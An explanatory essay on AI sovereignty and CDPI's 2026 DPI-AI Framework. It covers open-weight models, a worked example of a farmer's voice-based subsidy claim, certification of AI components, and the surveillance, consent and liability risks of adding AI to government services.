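Varma's impatience with talk of a sovereign LLM means he takes a side in a wider argument about AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on. Sengupta, Barbosa and Samdub (2025), in *Understanding interrelationships between AI and digital public infrastructure*, use the legal scholar Luca Belli's demanding definition, under which a sovereign country can understand and develop AI systems while keeping "control, agency, and, ultimately, self-determination" over them. They note that the chipmaker Nvidia also promotes "sovereign AI", as a market for its products. A government could therefore buy a system sold as sovereign AI and become more dependent on a foreign supplier.

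Varma's designs imply a modest version of sovereignty, though the keynote did not define the term. The country keeps its records in its own systems, sets the standards for access and treats the AI model as a replaceable part. If the supplier raises its prices or withdraws, the government connects a different model to the same APIs. Switching takes some work, since a team must test the new model in every language it serves and rewrite instructions that suited the old one, but it is much easier than moving a country's records out of a supplier's private system. Gateway House's *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026) makes a similar case for combining foreign innovation with local control, and presents India's DPI as an alternative to American private systems and Chinese state-led ones.

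Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, disagreed on the day Varma spoke. He said India must build its own core AI technology or risk becoming a "digital colony" (Ziyauddin, 2026, *'Sovereignty Will Always Trump Technical Beads'*). Sarvam sells Indian-built models, so Raghavan has a commercial interest in this view, but the evidence from India and Brazil gives it some support.

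Jugalbandi used a public collection of Indian language data that India controlled, but its answers came from a GPT model controlled by OpenAI, an American company. Sengupta and colleagues also found that Jugalbandi's website had gone offline and that its long-term use was unclear, about a year after its creator told the Bengaluru audience it would soon reach all Indians. In Brazil, two federal technology companies run a "Government Cloud" that relies on Google, Oracle, Amazon and Huawei. Sengupta and colleagues think DPI could increase sovereignty by supplying data and computing power for domestic AI, but they found few working examples and limited evidence of public benefit.

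One of their examples is Open Cloud Compute, a proposed network of small Indian data centres built to common standards. Its backers include EkStep, Varma's former employer. A small business could compare providers and move between them, much as a UPI user can change payment apps. This would reduce dependence on any one cloud company, but the data centres would still need advanced chips, which India has to import.

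Chatham House, a British think tank, broadly supports DPI but identifies the same limit. *The case for expanding digital public infrastructure* (2025) argues that countries can gain real influence over the technology they use, and cites Estonia's data exchange system, X-Road, whose open-source code others have adopted. It also says sovereignty has limits "that a DPI approach cannot resolve", above all in cloud computing, where new entrants need huge amounts of capital. Gaia-X, Europe's attempt at a shared cloud, is still not a serious alternative to Amazon or Microsoft.

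A white paper from the Indian government's chief scientific adviser proposed treating computing power, datasets and models as digital public goods. In an essay for *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), a collection by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India replied that this would distribute access within India without improving India's position among the countries that compete for chips. He would rather India became hard to replace in part of the chip supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors, and used that as leverage. This may be good advice for India, but Malawi or Trinidad and Tobago could hardly follow it.

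India's government is not relying on DPI alone either. At the summit it set a target of 100,000 AI chips in its national computing programme by the end of 2026. On 3 December the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that AI would reshape the global order and make both national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial (Hindustan Times, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*, 2026). His view is compatible with both Varma's approach and Raghavan's.

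### What open-weight models change

A country can use an open-weight model instead of training its own or renting one from a foreign company, though much of this dispute is framed as a choice between those two. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The best of these models are Chinese and are only some months behind the strongest closed models. Chatham House noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen all ranked highly in global comparisons.

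This strengthens Varma's case considerably. A team building Jugalbandi today could replace GPT with an open-weight model on a server in India, adapt it to local languages and keep citizens' questions inside the country, and no foreign company could switch it off. A good free model also gives a government more bargaining power with suppliers of closed ones. For a small country that wants a chatbot for welfare claims, training a national model from scratch now looks like poor value.

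Raghavan's worry still applies, though. The server needs imported chips, and a country that builds its services around Chinese models relies on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones, which they could stop doing. A model is also harder to inspect than ordinary open-source software. Programmers can read an identity system's code line by line, but a model consists of billions of numbers, so political bias or a hidden flaw from its training could be very difficult to find.

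Being some months behind probably matters little for crop advice, but it could matter a lot for security. Ashish Bharadwaj of Gateway House gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown software flaws without human help, and warns that the safety of a country's critical systems may depend on a foreign company's goodwill. Identity and payment systems are obvious targets. A government that follows Varma's advice will have more of these systems to protect, and may need access to the strongest foreign models to find their flaws before attackers do.

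## CDPI's 2026 plan for connecting AI to government systems

CDPI published the *DPI-AI Framework*, a design for adding AI to public services, on 2 February 2026, 18 days before Varma's keynote in New Delhi. Varma argued in the speech that countries with good DPI should do well from AI. The framework describes how a ministry would connect the two. CDPI's *Thought Leadership* page lists no authors for the paper, so it is best read as the organisation's position and not as Varma's.

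CDPI argues against buying a separate AI system for each purpose. Under its plan, AI would stay outside the existing identity, payment and data exchange systems and connect to them through shared standards. A ministry could then add AI one piece at a time, in line with the "+1" approach, and replace a piece without rebuilding the rest. CDPI published the framework as a vision paper and doesn't recommend particular models or products, so a ministry that wanted to follow it would still have to choose or build the software.

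### The three parts

An AI Block is a single AI function, such as translating a sentence or categorising a request, that other programs can call and auditors can check. Blocks can also do more specialised jobs, such as verifying identities and issuing credentials, according to Biometric Update's *Center for DPI unveils framework for AI-ready nations*. CDPI suggests that existing digital public goods could become AI Blocks.

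A DPI Workflow is the sequence of steps that produces a service. It determines when to call a block, which data to fetch, which policy rule to apply and when to send a case to an official. A Public Agent is the part people interact with, such as a voice line for citizens or an assistant for the officials who handle their cases. It uses AI, but a public institution remains accountable for it.

Some of the tasks on CDPI's list don't need AI. Checking the digital signature on a certificate, for example, is arithmetic and gives the same answer every time, whereas matching a face to a photograph gives a probability. A ministry should test the two differently, even if it calls both AI Blocks.

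CDPI also wants safeguards to become "callable infrastructure". One example might be a consent service that a workflow must call before reading someone's medical record. It would protect people only if the records system refused any request without the service's approval, because a careless developer could otherwise leave the call out.

To connect AI to government systems, CDPI points to open standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced. Drupal's *What is MCP?* lists three components: the host, which is the AI application; the client, which is software inside the host that handles communication; and the server, which gives access to a data source or tool. A land registry, for example, could run a server that lets any compatible AI application look up a plot by its number. Connecting five AI applications to twenty government systems could take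 a hundred custom connections, but with a common standard, each of the 25 only has to support that standard once.

CDPI compares this to what APIs did for earlier digital systems. MCP is open, so a government can use it without using Anthropic's models. But a common format doesn't determine who should have access to what. A registry that let any agent read every farmer's land record could still comply with MCP, so registries need their own permission rules.

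### A farmer applies for a subsidy by voice

Hilton's *DPI in the AI Era* builds on CDPI's framework and uses the example of a farmer who applies for a climate subsidy. Currently, staff often have to check the applicant's identity, copy information between departments' systems and then tell the applicant the result.

The table below adapts Hilton's example to the three parts of the framework. The parts, including translation and classification blocks, policy rules and human oversight, come from CDPI's paper. The phone call, the two-hectare limit and the checks for errors are illustrations.

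| Step | Part of the framework | AI, fixed rule or person |
|---|---|---|
| A farmer phones and explains in her own language that she farms 1.2 hectares and wants the subsidy | Public Agent | AI |
| Software turns her speech into text and translates it | AI Blocks | AI |
| Software picks the scheme that fits her request | AI Block | AI |
| The agent reads the details back, and she confirms or corrects them | Public Agent | Person (the farmer) |
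| She proves her identity with a one-time code, and the system fetches her land record | DPI Workflow | Fixed rule |
| The system checks that the farm is no larger than two hectares and that she hasn't already claimed | DPI Workflow | Fixed rule |
| An official reviews any refusal, and any claim that doesn't match the land record | DPI Workflow | Person (the official) |
| The payment system sends the money to her account | DPI Workflow | Fixed rule |

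Suppose the speech software turns 1.2 hectares into 12, which is over the limit. The farmer should hear the wrong number when the agent reads it back. If she misses it, the land record still has 1.2, and the mismatch goes to an official. The mistake delays her subsidy but doesn't stop her from getting it.

Translation errors can be harder to catch. The software might translate her word for millet as "sorghum", then translate "sorghum" back into her word for millet when it reads out the details. Because she would hear the right crop, she would confirm the details without knowing that the software had the wrong one. Someone who speaks both languages would have to check a sample of calls to find the problem.

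The software might also file her request under drought loans. The workflow would then apply the loan rules correctly and turn her down for a loan she never asked for, and the log would show a valid decision at every step. An official reviewing the refusal would need to hear the original call, because the refusal would look right from the translated text.

The worst case may be a farmer who hangs up because the software cannot recognize her accent. She never applies, so there is no refusal to review. A ministry would notice this only if it counted abandoned calls by language and region.

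### Does DPI have to come first?

The farmer's claim depends on an accurate land record. If the registry still lists her late father as the owner, better speech recognition won't help her. *New framework argues government AI depends on strong DPI* (Liang, 2026) reported CDPI's view that governments must build trusted digital infrastructure before AI can scale across public services.

Hans Wijayasuriya, a senior Sri Lankan official, took the same position on the panel that followed Varma's keynote on 20 February. He said that a government needed clean data, reliable APIs and capable institutions before it added AI, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He acknowledged that he might be wrong in six months. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank thought AI could also help build these foundations by speeding up data work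 that people used to do by hand.

The order probably matters less for simple services. A voice line that only explains the rules of a subsidy needs no identity or payment system, so a country with weak DPI could run such a line now. DPI is needed when the AI has to look up a person's records or pay her.

### Who rechecks an AI Block?

CDPI lists eleven challenges for its design, covering safeguards, procurement and governance. One is how to certify an AI Block. CDPI warns that "AI Blocks can change behaviour over time, making one-time approval insufficient." It says someone must be clearly responsible for validating blocks against known criteria, with continuing oversight, and suggests continuous certification as one approach.

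A block's results can change if the supplier updates the underlying model without telling the ministry, or if a developer rewrites the model's instructions. They can also change when the model stays the same but its users change, for example when the service opens in a region with a different dialect. Running an open-weight model on a government server prevents surprise updates by the supplier, but it doesn't help with a new dialect.

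Continuous certification would need a set of test cases with known answers, such as recordings of farmers with correct transcripts. An examiner would run the block on them before launch, after every update and at regular intervals. If too many answers were wrong, the workflow would switch to an older version or send calls to people.

The tests would have to be large. If the share of recordings a block gets wrong rose from 4% to 6%, a test of 200 recordings would show about 12 errors instead of 8, which could easily be chance. A test of 2,000 would show about 120 instead of 80, which is very unlikely to be chance. A country with 20 languages would therefore need roughly 40,000 recordings, and would have to replace some of them regularly so that suppliers couldn't tune their products to the test. The checks would probably be weakest for languages with few speakers, in which AI systems often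 make the most mistakes.

It's also unclear who should do this work. A supplier wants its own product to pass, and a ministry that has announced a launch date wants to meet it. An independent regulator would be the natural choice, but a small country may have few people with the skills. Several countries could share a testing laboratory, at least for languages they have in common.

Another of the eleven challenges is telling public blocks from private ones. A ministry that used a company's translation service as part of a decision about benefits, for example, would need to know whether it could inspect the service and keep using it after the contract ended. India already has a dispute of this kind over Digi Yatra, a facial recognition system for airline passengers that handles the personal data of more than 100 million Indians. Rajkotwala and Jadhav report that the Delhi High Court is examining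 whether the rights to the software belong to the foundation that runs the system or to its former supplier.

### What the UN-backed safeguards add

The Universal DPI Safeguards Framework is a UN-backed guide to building digital public infrastructure without harming or excluding people. The Universal DPI Safeguards Initiative, which publishes it, sorts the recommendations by who is responsible and by stage, from the first idea to operations and maintenance, with separate lists for governments and regulators. The framework partly answers CDPI's question about responsibility, because it assigns duties that continue after a system launches.

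Its recommended practices include giving people accessible ways to seek a remedy, providing information about every component of a system and highlighting cases of discrimination and failure. These would help the farmer whose claim went to the wrong scheme. But they are general duties, and a regulator would still have to decide at what error rate a translation block should lose its certificate.

New America's *An Agentic Shield* said the safeguards did not address the use of AI as a tool. UNDP's *How the DPG Standard and the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework* refers to recent updates, so the gap may have narrowed. UNDP's *Bridging AI and DPI for Long-term Development* describes the safeguards as a strong foundation for adding AI to DPI.

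Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, told the summit panel that countries do better when they discuss safeguards early. A government that measures only efficiency "will probably rush ahead and leave people out", he said. UNDP was helping several countries apply the safeguards, he added. Co-Develop and the Gates Foundation, which also fund CDPI, supported the work. CDPI should therefore find it easy to build the safeguards into its advice, but a country that wants an outside check on that advice will have to find one elsewhere.

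### Errors, surveillance and liability

Wijayasuriya warned the panel that "bias, opacity, at scale would mean harm at scale". If speech software records the wrong farm size in 2% of five million applications, the errors affect 100,000 farmers. If the read-back and the land record catch nine in ten of those errors, 10,000 farmers still have a wrong figure on file.

Sharing blocks makes such errors more uniform. Clerks tend to make different mistakes, so a farmer turned away by one may succeed with another. If six ministries use the same translation block, they will all get the same word wrong, but one correction will fix it for all six.

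CDPI's design deals with this problem fairly well on paper. Fixed rules control the payment, people review difficult cases and the log helps investigators find everyone affected by a fault. But if the workflow flags a tenth of the five million claims and an official can review 50 a day, the reviews will take 10,000 working days, or a year's work for more than 40 officials. Officials under that pressure may start approving whatever the software recommends.

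The design is weaker against surveillance. To make services auditable, a government has to record who asked for what and which data the system used. If it links those records by identity number, it could see one person's illnesses, debts and benefit claims in one place. Engineers can reduce the risk by giving each block only the data it needs. The translation block, for instance, doesn't need the farmer's name, although her voice may still identify her. But a government that wants to watch people can change the settings, so only the law and independent courts can stop it.

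Consent is another weak point. Wijayasuriya noted that a person's consent could itself be AI-generated. If an agent agrees to share data on the farmer's behalf, the system might hold a perfect record of her consent even though she never made the choice. Gateway House raises a related concern that public systems did not necessarily collect their data for AI training. A farmer who gives her land record for a subsidy hasn't obviously agreed to let a company train a model on it.

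Of the objections to the design, liability is the least resolved. If the farmer loses her subsidy because of a translation error, the log may show which block failed, but it can't show whether the ministry, the block's supplier, the workflow's operator or the body that certified the block should compensate her. CDPI's principle that institutions remain accountable suggests that she should be able to claim from the ministry, which could then recover the money from its supplier. As with digital certificates, a law or contract would have to establish this.

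Speaking on the panel, Saibal Chakraborty of Boston Consulting Group, which has worked on AI platforms for India's government and the state of Telangana, called for "accountable institutions" to manage access to public data. His example was a company Telangana set up to run its AI work. It is a Section 8 company, the same type of non-profit as UPI's operator, which India's freedom of information law does not cover. The law may well cover Telangana's company because the state owns it, but its legal form does not guarantee that.

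### Who should run the workflows?

Hilton works for OpenFn, which makes open-source workflow software. He argues that governments should own the workflow layer because whoever controls it controls the connections between AI models and the state's records. If one company supplies the models, the safety controls and the connections, a government will find it very expensive to leave. He cites the precedent of payments, where Vocalink, a Mastercard company, became entrenched in many countries before public alternatives were ready. He sees a similar danger if AI projects in poorer countries adopt OpenAI's platform for managing agents because it is convenient.

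With a public workflow layer, a ministry could send some requests to one model and some to another, compare the results and make suppliers compete on price, quality and safety. It could also remove personal details before a request reaches an outside company. Hilton suggests publishing some of the activity data, much as flight-tracking websites show aircraft, so that outsiders could monitor public services in real time. That would help with accountability, but in a village with few applicants, even data without names could reveal who had applied.

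OpenFn sells services around this software, so it would benefit if governments took Hilton's advice. But his argument about switching costs is sound, and a government could act on it with someone else's software. Open-source code makes switching easier, though staff who have built hundreds of workflows in one tool will still be reluctant to move to another.

Hilton and Wijayasuriya disagree more deeply about how much freedom to give the AI. Hilton wants to keep a service's rules separate from the AI agents, which would trigger workflows that people designed in advance. Wijayasuriya was excited by a more flexible approach. He told the panel that a conventional system handles four or five scenarios, whereas AI could handle "a billion scenarios", each with its own set of API calls. That flexibility could be very useful to a widow who needs a death certificate, a pension transfer and a change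 to a land title, and doesn't know which to request first. But nobody can test a billion sequences beforehand. A sensible compromise would be to let the AI decide which approved workflows to run and in what order, while fixed rules control what each one can change or pay.

### Who has adopted it?

The best example of this kind of system in use is in Thailand, where UNICEF and the health ministry use OpenFn to connect Primero, a case management system, to a government AI model that assesses risks to vulnerable children. When a child arrives at a crisis centre, the caseworker sees the assessment alongside the child's medical history. Hilton says the ministry could replace the model at little cost if a better one appeared. He doesn't report how accurate the assessments are or how often caseworkers overrule them, and he doesn't present the project as a use of CDPI's framework.

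India has taken the most formal step. In August 2026 CDPI signed a memorandum of understanding with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, and the National e-Governance Division, part of the IT ministry. The three will build AI and DPI "in tandem", according to CDPI (2026). Its announcement names DigiLocker, Entity Locker and API Setu as foundations, and lists easier business regulation and wider access to credit among the goals. It gives no budget, timetable or first project, and it doesn't mention the DPI-AI Framework. The agreement makes CDPI, which says it has no political alignment, a formal partner of the Indian government.

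No government outside India appears to have announced that it is using the framework. In June 2026 Bhashini, the Indian government's language AI programme, agreed to work with Kathmandu University's Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure and Artificial Intelligence, according to IANS's *BHASHINI's open DPI can transform digital access for millions across South Asia* (2026). The agreement covers Nepali language data and speech recordings rather than the framework, and the university's centre is separate from CDPI. In Sri Lanka, UNDP has helped start discussions about combining AI with DPI, and Wijayasuriya told the panel that he expected big advances there within two to three years.
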